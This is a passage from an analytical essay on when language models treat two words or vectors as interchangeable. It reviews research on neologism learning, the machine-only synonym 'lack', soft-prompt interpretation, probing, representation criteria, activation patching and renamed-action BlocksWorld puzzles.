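The strict version has the opposite weakness, since one odd context can decide the result and the largest distance never shrinks as the tester adds contexts. A report is more informative if it gives the average distance, the largest distance and the share of contexts that exceed the tolerance. If 300 randomly chosen contexts contain no failure, we can also be about 95% confident that the pair fails in fewer than 1% of contexts from the same source. But if that source is a collection of hospital records, it may never include the historian.

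Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, uses the similar-sounding term "$\varepsilon$-substitutive" for something rather different. Let $A$ be a set of texts with questions about them, and $A'$ the new texts that result from replacing expressions in $A$ with synonyms. A model is $\varepsilon$-substitutive over $A$ if

$$\max\big(0,\ \text{accuracy on } A - \text{accuracy on } A'\big) \le \varepsilon$$

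Duneau's definition evaluates a model using known synonyms, whereas behavioural substitutability uses a model to test whether it treats two terms as the same. Duneau takes the synonyms from the task itself, counting expressions as synonymous if the correct answers depend on them in the same way. The definition also compares accuracy rather than individual outputs, so errors can cancel out. For example, if a model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly both before and after the swaps, but gets ten entirely different questions wrong the second time, 20 of its answers have changed while its accuracy has stayed the same. Duneau also gives a stricter definition, which requires the same output for a text and all its synonymous variants. This is much closer to behavioural substitutability with a tolerance of zero.

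Duneau tested small models, some simulated quantum circuits and some neural networks, on stories about people moving between rooms. The models' accuracy seemed to fall as the number of synonyms rose, perhaps partly because stories with more synonyms tended to be longer. The choice of what to compare also matters. In one trained model, the internal representations of verbs for handling objects did not group neatly by meaning, but the synonyms of "grab" did group together when Duneau compared only the verbs' effect on the questions the model had to answer.

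### How training makes words interchangeable

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that training a model to predict text works like an experiment in which one circumstance changes at a time. In the sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", replacing "dog" with "cat" changes the last word to "Katze", and replacing "German" with "French" changes it to "chien". Replacing "word" with "token" leaves "Hund" unchanged. A model that altered its prediction after this last swap would predict worse for at least one version of the sentence, so training pushes it to treat "word" and "token" alike here.

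The loss that training reduces makes this precise. Suppose that a certain continuation follows a text with frequency $y$ and that the model gives it probability $x$. The average loss is

$$L = -\,y \ln x - (1 - y)\ln(1 - x)$$

which is lowest when $x = y$. If the same continuation follows two words equally often in otherwise identical texts, the best prediction is therefore the same for both. Say that the continuation follows "bought a" half the time and "purchased a" half the time. A model that predicts 0.5 in both cases has an average loss of 0.693. If it predicts 0.4 after one verb and 0.6 after the other, its loss rises to 0.714. The penalty is small, but it recurs with every pair of texts like these.

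Models also have limited capacity. Even the largest GPT-2 has only 1,600 numbers in each embedding, far fewer than the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Pietsch thinks this forces the model to compress and so favours simple solutions. It would waste capacity to learn what "buy" and "purchase" have in common separately for each word.

This is a good reason to expect approximate substitutability, but training rewards treating words alike only to the extent that the same text follows them, whether or not they are synonyms. "Purchase" is more formal than "buy", so different things may follow it, and the best predictions will differ a little. Words can also be interchangeable in only one kind of text. "Word" and "token", for example, are not interchangeable in "She put a ___ in the slot machine". And the training text may not show which words matter. If a model were trained only on the sentence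 about "Hund" and a second one reading "the English token 'cat' translates to the French 'chat'", nothing in that text would show which of the three replacements had changed the ending. Pietsch also concedes that training may settle on a poor solution.

Even perfect synonyms can differ in how often a model writes them. A well-trained model learns how often people use each word, so it will write "buy" more often than "purchase" if "buy" is more common in its training text. The definition of behavioural substitutability requires only that two words be interchangeable in what the model reads, not that they be equally likely in what it writes.

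### Contexts where a model should notice the swap

In some contexts, a model that treats two terms for the same thing alike is making a mistake. For example, we cannot swap "Superman" and "Clark Kent" in reports of Lois Lane's beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* calls this difficulty referential opacity. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) define a context as opaque if filling its gap with two expressions that denote the same thing on their own can produce sentences with different meanings. They proved that if the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings and positions of its parts, no language with such contexts can give every expression a fixed meaning.

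Researchers first trained small models on an artificial language of logical formulas. When every symbol had a fixed value, a simple classifier could tell from a GPT-2-like model's vectors whether two formulas had the same value, with 98.8% accuracy. The researchers then changed the rules so that a negation in one place could reverse the value of symbols elsewhere. Accuracy fell to 79.9%, although the formulas looked the same.

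For English, Wu and colleagues paired names with descriptions, such as "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space", and kept only pairs that the model could match when prompted. They labelled sentences such as "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" as equivalent. They labelled "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" as not equivalent, since she may not know that Gagarin went to space. A classifier trained on the vectors of GPT-2-XL or BERT-large got every simple pair right, but it could have done so by recognising verbs such as "wants". Wu and colleagues therefore joined both kinds of clause in each sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", so that the answer depended on which clause contained the substituted phrase. Accuracy dropped to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, when guessing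 would give 50%.

This result is limited evidence about behaviour, because the classifier read the models' vectors, and a simple classifier may miss information that a model can use. The labels are also debatable, because "She wants to meet the first person in space" can be read as true whenever she wants to meet Gagarin, even if she doesn't know he was the first person in space. Wu and colleagues expected that people without training would probably judge such pairs equivalent. GPT-2-XL and BERT-large are far weaker than the models of 2026, so their failure is poor evidence about current models.

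Later work has tested answers directly. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) gives an example in which Mary has told her friends something about Madrid, and a language model concludes that she has told them something about the capital of Spain. The paper counts this as an error because Mary might not know that Madrid is the capital. But the model is again right on one reading, since the city she talked about is the capital of Spain. A clearer test would state that Mary does not know this and ask whether she would agree that she had talked about the capital. A competent model should then give different answers for "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain", so failing the substitution test would count in its favour.

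*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) examines how well systems work out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. Large language models had effectively solved many pronoun-reference benchmarks, but on some kinds of pronouns in standard collections of text they were less accurate than older systems built for the task. The ranking of the systems therefore depended on the evaluation. Tests of opaque contexts are probably just as sensitive to their wording, so testers should decide which reading of each sentence counts as correct before they run the model.

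## Swapping words in the prompt: learned new words and synonyms that only machines share

Researchers can't easily know in advance what an existing word means to a model, because the model learned it from more text than anyone could read. With a new word, they can choose what the model learns. They can then ask the model what the word means, replace the word with the model's answer, and check whether the model still behaves the same way.

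### Teaching a frozen model a new word

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposed neologism learning, which adds one token to a model's vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding. The model therefore works as before on any prompt without the new word. The researchers argued that models and people have different concepts, and that if we use an existing word like "good" for a model's concept, we will tend to assume that it matches ours. In one demonstration, Google's Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring ones. They then asked Gemma for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, and for answers that were "extremely not" good. Gemma scored the first group 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second 3.2, although the training had never included "not".

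*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on seven kinds of answer: those that were long, short, a single sentence, flattering to the user, refusals, wrong, or filled with the word "like" as often as possible. For each kind, a strong language model wrote three answers to each of 700 questions, which gave 2,100 training examples. Every question ended with a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where the tilde marks the new word. The model being trained, Gemma-3-4B-IT, receives that word as a single vector, without its spelling.

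The vector started as a copy of the embedding of "accurate" or "single". Training then compared the desired answer, $y^+$, with Gemma's usual answer, $y^-$. If $\Delta(y)$ is how much the logarithm of an answer's probability has changed since training began, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y^+) - \Delta(y^-)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y^+)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

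where $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. The first term falls when the desired answer gains probability relative to the usual one. The second falls only when the desired answer itself becomes more probable, so training cannot succeed just by making the usual answer rarer.

Hewitt and colleagues then tried the word on 100 other questions and calculated how much of the target effect it reproduced:

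$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{result with the word} - \text{normal result}}{\text{result in the training examples} - \text{normal result}}$$

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged 1.9 sentences, which closes 41.0 of the 41.7-sentence gap, for a score of 98%. The average score over the seven words was 92%. It was only 70% when training made the desired answers more probable without comparing them to the usual ones. The method also worked for topics. On four of five, such as references to islands, the new word did about as well as a written instruction.

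### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for a list of synonyms for each new word. They also asked it twelve open questions about the word, such as what ~short responses are like, and Google's larger Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed the answers into one long instruction. They then replaced the new word with either a synonym or the long instruction and calculated the same score as before, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

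| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Uses "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** | **39%** |

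The 83% for long descriptions is striking because Gemma was trained on examples of each kind of answer but not on descriptions of them. But Gemini could identify what a word did even if Gemma described it incorrectly. Each of the twelve questions also asked for a ~flattery answer, or whichever kind was being tested, so Gemma's replies often displayed the behaviour. Its replies about ~flattery praised the user, and many of its replies about ~like were full of "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected this for ~like.

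A high score also doesn't mean that the description and the word have the same effect. The training examples for ~wrong were factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers, while the long description instructed the model to reply with a random word or a random string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. The description scored 127%, more than the word itself, because the judge (another language model) only rated how well the answers fitted the category "wrong", even though a random string is very different from an answer like "The capital of France is Lyon". Answers to ~short averaged 54.0 words and answers to its description 22.6, yet both scored over 100%. Behavioural substitutability would detect such differences because it compares the outputs with each other.

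The synonyms did much worse, perhaps partly because they reflect each embedding's starting word. ~like started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None scored above 5%. For ~short, which started from "accurate", the list included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. "Exact" scored 36%, not much more than the 27% for "accurate". Even "unique" and "unrivaled", two of the synonyms for ~flattery, could come from "single". Retraining each word from a different starting point would show which synonyms come from the training examples.

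A sensible human synonym can also fail. Gemma gave "detailed" as a synonym for ~long, but asking for "a detailed answer" scored −6%, with answers averaging 733 words instead of the usual 778. (The −1% in the table comes from the paper's summary, which does not quite match its full list of synonyms.) Even ~long scored only 36%. Gemma's normal answers were already long and probably detailed, so asking for detail may have added nothing, and the low score doesn't show that the word has a different meaning for Gemma.

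### The discovery of "lack"

The best-known synonym came from an informal early experiment with the single-sentence word. When the researchers asked for ten synonyms, Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Its list began with "no", "lack" and "absence" and ended with "void". In the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt recalls that the researchers had hoped for words like "short" or "concise" and considered the list a negative result.

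When Hewitt and colleagues added "Give me a lack answer" to prompts, Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median response from Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose embeddings they had not changed, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Asked for a lack answer about how to make tiramisu, Gemma answered "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, meaning words that look unrelated to people but have a similar effect on a model.

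On the scale used in the table, "lack" scores 65%. For comparison, these are the average numbers of sentences when the researchers put other words from Gemma's later lists into the same request:

| Word in "Give me a ___ answer" | Sentences |
|---|---|
| statement | 7.0 |
| assertion | 13.1 |
| **lack** | **15.8** |
| text | 17.7 |
| declaration | 21.5 |
| citation | 37.1 |
| record | 42.8 |
| (no request) | 42.9 |

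"Record" had no effect, so an odd noun is not enough to shorten an answer. But "text" worked nearly as well as "lack", and "statement" worked much better than either. "Lack" stands out because it is a surprising word to have this effect, although the effect was not unusually large.

### Does "lack" mean brevity to the model?

It is tempting to conclude that "lack" means brevity to Gemma. The argument would be:

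1. The new word means brevity to Gemma.
2. "Lack" has the same effect on Gemma as the new word.
3. Words that have the same effect on a model mean the same to it.
4. Therefore, "lack" means brevity to Gemma.

The new word may mean "one sentence long" rather than "brief", because its training examples were single sentences. Its embedding may also have an effect only inside the trained request, "Give me a ___ answer", instead of working like an ordinary word. Hewitt and colleagues tested this second possibility for five of their seven new words. The average score was 101% in the trained request, 75% in a set of requests that included rephrasings such as "Answer in a ~short manner", and 52% when a request combined two new words. When the request contained "not", about 24% of the effect remained, although none should have. The new words therefore work outside the trained request, but less flexibly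 than English adjectives. Longer training on sixteen kinds of request, six of them negated, raised the 75% average to 96%.

Later researchers have trained or tested new words more broadly. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) teaches a word through several forms of question and compares the result with a random vector, since any unfamiliar vector might change the model's behaviour. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), a model that reads both text and images learned embeddings for "wug" and "wugs". It could then write the words, choosing between singular and plural in sentences such as "There is one wug on the left and two small ___ on the right". In one case it ended the sentence after "I drew four more", which is also grammatical. Tests like these are closer to how we would check whether a person has learned a word.

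**Whether the effect is the same.** Gemma wrote far more sentences with "lack" (15.8) than with the new word (1.9). The number of sentences is also a poor measure of brevity. Gemma's tiramisu recipe has six sentences but only 11 words, including its opening remarks, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's reply to the same request has four sentences and 20 words. In the blog post, Hewitt mentions some evidence that the two words do have a similar effect. When asked directly for a single-sentence answer, Gemma does not adopt the clipped tone that it uses with both "lack" and the new word. If a systematic comparison confirmed this, the two words would match in style as well as roughly in length, and "lack" would describe the new word better than "single-sentence" does.

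Two phrases can have the same effect on a model's answers without having the same meaning. "My train leaves in two minutes" may shorten the answers as "be brief" does, but only because the model can infer from the sentence's ordinary meaning that a short answer is more useful. Something similar may happen with "lack". "A lack answer" is not normal English, but a reader would probably take it to mean an answer that lacks something. Gemma's recipe fits this reading, since it leaves out the eggs, the sugar and all the quantities. Gemma also used "lack" in its ordinary sense when it listed the word, between "no" and "absence", as a synonym for "without".

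I find this explanation more plausible than a hidden second meaning, because it relies only on the English the model has already learned. It would also explain why "lack" works on Gemini. But the evidence is mixed. Gemini-2.5-Pro's recipe includes mascarpone, eggs, sugar, coffee and cocoa, so it is closer to a brief answer than to an incomplete one. It is also unclear whether only machines share the synonym, because Hewitt and colleagues report no test with people, who might also write something sparse when asked for a "lack" answer.

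Other contexts could separate the two explanations:

| Test | If "lack" means brief | If "lack" has its ordinary meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Give me a lack list of the days of the week." | All seven days, without comment | Some days may be missing |
| "Give me a lack but complete answer." | As easy as "brief but complete" | The two demands conflict |
| "The meeting was very lack. It lasted only" | A short time, as after "brief" | No clear effect on the time |
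| "Give me a shortage answer." | No reason to expect a short answer | Probably a short answer too |

The test with "shortage" also needs unrelated nouns, such as "carpet", to show how much of the effect comes from the odd grammar. Researchers could use similar tests on the strange words that appear in some models' written reasoning.

It seems safe to predict that no competent model will treat "lack" and "brevity" alike in "The plants died from a ___ of water". So the two are not synonyms in general, and "lack" could at most have an additional sense in requests for answers. Hewitt and colleagues found that in one kind of request, "lack" reproduces part of the new word's effect on the number of sentences. This is a surprising finding about behaviour, but it does not establish what "lack" means to Gemma.

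### New words in a second model

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method with the open model Mistral 7B Instruct. They trained ~short for answers under 50 words and ~kidmode for answers that a child in primary school could follow. They compared the new words with a plain written instruction and with fine-tuning by LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model's layers. LoRA adjusted about 3.4 million numbers, whereas each new word needed only 4,096.

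| Method | Short answers | Answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Written instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The negative score for fine-tuning is misleading because it comes largely from answers in which the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Measured by the median instead of the mean, fine-tuning scored 86.9%. Park and colleagues did not look for the best settings for fine-tuning, so the comparison does not show that new words are better in general. The written instruction did as well as the new word for short answers and clearly better for children's answers, so neither new word expressed anything that English could not.

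Mistral gave "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct" as synonyms of ~short, and "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple" as synonyms of ~kidmode. These are ordinary human synonyms, so the method does not always produce strange ones like "lack". They also look like thesaurus entries, since "momentary" and "fleeting" are synonyms of "brief" when it describes time but not when it describes answers.

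Mistral also made up words to describe ~kidmode, including "Poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these words were failed attempts to output ~kidmode itself, a token the model had rarely or never had to produce in training. That seems more likely than the model having a private vocabulary for the concept.

When Park and colleagues asked about language technology, "not ~kidmode" gave a more technical answer than "~kidmode", and "anti-~kidmode" gave a more technical one still. They think the word marks a position on a scale. But Mistral's normal answers are already fairly technical, averaging 3.0 out of 10 for suitability for children, so "not ~kidmode" may just have removed the word's effect. Only the "anti-~kidmode" answer supports the idea of a scale, and it is a single example.

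### Trained vectors and the words nearest to them

Neologism learning grew out of an older technique called soft prompting, in which researchers train a short sequence of vectors and insert it into a frozen model's input, usually at the beginning. The vectors replace a written instruction. To find out what they mean, one could look up the word whose embedding is nearest to each vector, without running the model.

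Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how badly this can go wrong. They trained vectors for GPT-2 to do five sorting tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. At the same time, they pulled the vectors towards a text of their choice. If $\ell(p)$ is the error that the model makes on the task with the vectors $p$, and $e$ stands for the embeddings of the $L$ tokens in the chosen text, training minimised

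$$\ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - e \rVert^2}{L}$$

with $\gamma = 0.01$. They used 62 texts that had nothing to do with the tasks, 32 of them instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the nearest words matched the chosen text by 94% or more on average, and accuracy dropped by no more than 2% of its value. On the remaining task the match was 86% and the drop 2.3%. One set of vectors, which rated film reviews on a five-point scale, had a line of computer code as its nearest words. It was right 50.5% of the time, about as often as vectors trained without any chosen text.

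Choosing a correct description of the task instead of an irrelevant text did not help, since accuracy still dropped by about 1.5% on average. Part of the explanation is that each word's embedding is surrounded by a region of infinitely many vectors that are closer to it than to any other word. The model's many layers can respond very differently to two vectors in the same region, so looking up the nearest word discards differences that affect the model's behaviour. Accuracy dropped even less in larger versions of GPT-2, by only 0.2% for film reviews in the largest.

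Khashabi and colleagues deliberately pushed their vectors towards misleading words. The nearest words may be more informative without that pressure. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested this by training one to three vectors to help Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from Alibaba, find objects in pictures, and then replacing each vector with its nearest word. On nine sets of pictures, the average accuracy score was 8.9 without the vectors, 13.1 with them and 9.9 with the nearest words. The nearest words preserved about a quarter of the improvement. On the six sets where they helped at all, they preserved a third, although the paper's main text says "most". Some of even this gain could come from inserting almost any extra token, because training started from the embedding of a blank space and the nearest words stayed close to it.

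### Translating vectors into text

A full description might preserve more of a vector's effect than the nearest words do. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to read a sequence of 20 vectors and describe the task they prompt a model to do. For one sequence that prompts a model to pick the better of two options, it wrote an instruction to identify the correct answer and return "A" or "B". They tested the translations by using them as prompts in place of the vectors, which is a form of plug-in evaluation. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct output, the vectors scored 0.7 and the translations 0.22, or about 32% of the vectors' performance. An earlier method, InSPEcT, reached 13%.

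These percentages are not comparable with the 83% for Gemma's long descriptions, because they are shares of the whole score, while the 83% is a share of the improvement over normal behaviour. A low score also does not necessarily mean the translation is wrong. On the tasks used for training, the original human-written instructions scored only about 0.2. Vectors can adjust a model in ways that a correct description of the task cannot, for example by setting the exact format of the answers.

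Kongsomjit and colleagues also gave the translations to GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, where they worked at least as well. They reasoned that prompts in real language usually work on other models, whereas gibberish that suits only one model does not. By that reasoning, the effect of "lack" on Gemini is evidence that Gemma and Gemini both treat it as ordinary English. However, *Your Model Already Knows* found that vectors, which are not English, can also work in other models. Vectors trained for Qwen3-VL-8B and put into the newer Qwen3.5-9B worked better than text descriptions of the same vectors on 18 of 20 sets of pictures. Related models may share some quirks, and since Google made both Gemma and Gemini, a test of "lack" on another company's models would be more informative.

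The same study included a control that plug-in evaluations should copy. The researchers had the model describe the objects in the training pictures while the vectors were active, then condensed the descriptions into a written prompt. This prompt scored 12.5, compared with 10.8 for a request that only named the objects. Repeating the procedure without the vectors produced a prompt that scored 12.2, so most of the improvement came from describing the pictures rather than from what the vectors had learned. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma almost the same questions without the new word, but they used the replies as material for Gemini's summary. Turning those replies into a separate description and scoring it would have shown how much of the 83% depended on the word.

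A model's description of a vector also depends on how the question is asked. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained ten vectors to make a model add or multiply the numbers that followed. Asked about the vectors alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When the question also included two numbers after the vectors, as in training, the model often named the right operation. With the vectors for adding one-digit numbers, it gave the correct sum 96% of the time but most often described their task as continuing a sequence. A model can therefore use a vector correctly and still describe it wrongly, so its description is a hypothesis to test.

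## Swapping vectors inside the model: information, use and words given new roles

Researchers can also make substitutions inside a model, by replacing the vectors it computes instead of the words in its input. These experiments can test whether the model uses the information in a vector. Inspecting the vector cannot show this, because an observer may be able to extract information that the model never uses. Similarly, a botanist can read a tree's age from its rings, but the rings do not guide the tree's growth.

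### Information in the embedding table

Grindrod and Grindrod wanted to test the idea that embeddings are mere placeholders, and that a model adds everything to do with meaning in its later layers. They used a standard algorithm to sort the 50,265 embeddings of RoBERTa-base, each 768 numbers long, into 200 clusters of nearby vectors. They set aside 74 clusters, mostly of symbols and word fragments. Some of the others followed spelling or grammar, such as a cluster of words ending in "-ing", but they listed 67 as clear examples of words related in meaning. One cluster contained "mother", "father" and "dad", another "smell", "scent" and "aroma", and another "split", "divided" and "separated".

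People can find a theme in almost any list of words, so the second part of the study is more convincing. It used ratings that psychologists had collected from the public for five properties of words. For each cluster, the researchers compared its words' ratings with those of 100,000 random samples of the same size. In a cluster with words like "horrible" and "terrible", 79% of the rated words fell into the three least pleasant of eight bands, compared with 18% of all rated words.

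| Property | Clusters with unusual ratings (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Concreteness | 60 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 36 |
| Pleasantness | 27 |
| Resemblance between a word's form and its meaning | 9 |
| Taboo | 6 |

In total, 73 clusters were unusual in at least one way. The threshold was so strict that chance would be unlikely to produce even one false alarm in the 1,000 comparisons. Very small samples did cause some errors, and Grindrod and Grindrod discount two of the six taboo clusters because each contained only one rated word. A cluster can also stand out because of a property related to the one being measured. For example, one of the remaining taboo clusters consists of medical terms, including "cancer" and "tumour", and the clusters for resemblance between form and meaning may reflect the number of syllables.

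This is good evidence that the embeddings are not placeholders. Grindrod and Grindrod also conclude that models need this information to understand text, but their study can't establish that because they never ran the model. The clusters would have been the same even if RoBERTa's layers ignored everything that the words in a cluster have in common. Training shaped the embeddings to improve predictions, so the model probably uses much of the information in them, but we can't tell from the clusters which information it uses. For example, people tend to learn common words early, so even if a model used only a word's frequency, its embeddings could still be used to estimate when people learn the word.

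### What a probe can establish

Researchers often look for information in contextual representations by training a probe, a small program that predicts some property of the text from the model's vectors. In an example from *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), a probe uses the vectors in the first layer of a translation program to predict whether the input was English or French. If it succeeds on new inputs, the vectors contain information about the input's language.

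In the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov calls it "less obvious" what else a successful probe establishes. A powerful probe may work out the answer from clues that the model itself could not put together. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt in which someone cleverer than you may be able to follow clues that you can't. Researchers therefore prefer very simple probes, reasoning that if a child can follow the clues, so can you. If a very simple probe succeeds, the model could plausibly use the information, but it may still not do so.

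A probe may also detect a different property from the intended one. Yetman discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to distinguish true from false statements using the vectors of Meta's LLaMA. The probes did well until the researchers tested them on negated versions of the statements, and some then scored below chance. They had probably learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

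### When a vector represents something

Philosophers usually require more of a representation than information. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's vectors represent a property of the text:

- The vectors carry information about the property.
- The model uses this information to perform its task.
- A vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

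A probe can test the first criterion. To test the second, Harding suggests editing a vector to remove the information and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove the information that the subject is singular, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. If they change to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" instead, the edit has disturbed something else. Such side effects are hard to avoid, since the same components of a vector carry information about many properties. An edit meant to remove whether the subject is singular or plural might also destroy information about the sentence's structure, and the model might produce the wrong verb for that reason instead.

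Harding illustrates the third criterion with an imagined case in which BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because one of its vectors misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing that vector until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to label the sentence grammatical.

Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for something to be a representation, and illustrates them with a map of Toronto. First, the map carries information about the streets. Second, a traveller can use that information. Soaking up spilled milk with the map would not count, because that does not use the information. Third, using the information lets the traveller find the way reliably, even if conditions change a little. Fourth, the map is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. The map also carries information about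 the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nothing the traveller does depends on the ink, so the map does not represent it.

Yetman leaves out misrepresentation, arguing that errors do not always explain failure. A map that is wrong about every street except the highways still works for a driver who keeps to the highways, and a perfectly accurate map will reliably mislead people who hold it the wrong way round. These examples show that the accuracy of a representation does not always determine whether people succeed in using it. But Harding requires only that a representation could be wrong, and the map with the wrong streets clearly meets that requirement. The criterion is worth keeping because without it we couldn't distinguish a vector that wrongly represents "waltzes" as a verb from one that correctly represents some other property, such as looking like a verb.

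The two accounts also differ in scope. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, and Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should help to explain journeys between any two points in the city. Behavioural substitutability involves the same choice between narrow and broad scope, because it holds over a stated set of contexts. A claim about one task is easier to test, but a vector that plays the same role in many tasks is a better candidate for a word's general meaning in the model.

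Good behaviour alone does not show that a model has a representation. Yetman describes a woman, Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road or had a habit of turning right that happened to get her there. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, makes a similar point about a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit both the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils, even if at most one of these rules describes what happens inside it.

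Budding distinguishes merely conforming to a rule from having an internal structure that causes the behaviour. In one of her examples, researchers edited a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin. The model then wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. The edit also changed answers to related questions, so it must have affected more than one memorised sentence.

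### How patching works

In patching, researchers replace a vector during a model's run and observe how the output changes. If they replace it with random numbers, a changed output only shows that the vector matters in some way, since damage to almost any part of a machine can affect what it does. Inserting a vector that the model computed on a different input is more informative, because a hypothesis about the vector's content then predicts a particular new output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this kind of swap an interchange intervention.

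A task used by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, makes a convenient example. A model reads "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". One hypothesis is that the model first works out whether the giver is the person named first or second, and then outputs the other person's name. We could test it as follows:

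1. Run the model on the text about the mango. The giver is the person named second, and the model outputs "Juana".
2. Run it on another text, "Omar and Lena found a coin in the park. Omar gave it to". Here the giver is the person named first, and the model outputs "Lena". Save the vector that supposedly represents the giver's position.
3. Run the model on the mango text again, but insert the saved vector in place of the corresponding one. Let the later layers continue from there.
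4. Check the output. If the hypothesis is right, the later layers now treat the giver as the person named first, so the model should output "Kristi".

Neither normal run produced "Kristi". If the saved vector had contained the answer itself, the model would have output "Lena", and if the vector had been irrelevant, the output would still have been "Juana". Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of texts and report how often the prediction is correct. A high score is evidence of use in Harding's sense, because the output changes as it should if the vector has the supposed content.

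### Renaming "pick up" as "attack"

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) uses internal substitutions to study what happens when familiar actions get new names. In the puzzle BlocksWorld, a player rearranges stacks of blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. The player can pick up a block only if it is on the table, nothing is on top of it and the player's hand is empty. In a disguised version called Mystery BlocksWorld, "pick up" becomes "attack", which requires "province", "planet" and "harmony" to be true. An attack makes all three false and makes "pain" true. The other actions become "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". Apart from the names, the two puzzles are identical.

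The researchers mainly studied QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba that writes out long chains of reasoning before answering. On 300 puzzles with four blocks each, its accuracy fell from 96% with the normal names to about a third with the "attack" names (the paper gives both 33% and 35%). Its average reasoning length rose from 3,633 tokens to 16,186. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 92% to 18%.

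This fall doesn't measure the effect of replacing "pick up" with "attack" alone. The disguised version also renames the descriptions of the blocks, and it states the rules as lists of facts that must be true before and after each action, whereas the normal version uses ordinary sentences such as "I can only pick up or unstack one block at a time". A comparison with other sets of names is more revealing, because these all use the disguised format:

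| Names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Accuracy of QwQ-32B |
|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

The random strings are a special case, because the model recognised the puzzle as BlocksWorld and translated the names back. The model did worst with sets of words whose meanings relate to each other differently from the four actions. Using "release" for picking up and "grasp" for putting down even reverses the usual meanings. But the old meanings can't be the only problem, since the model did no better with invented words like "flixate" than with "attack". It may also lack the help it normally gets from familiar words.

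#### Vectors that become more alike

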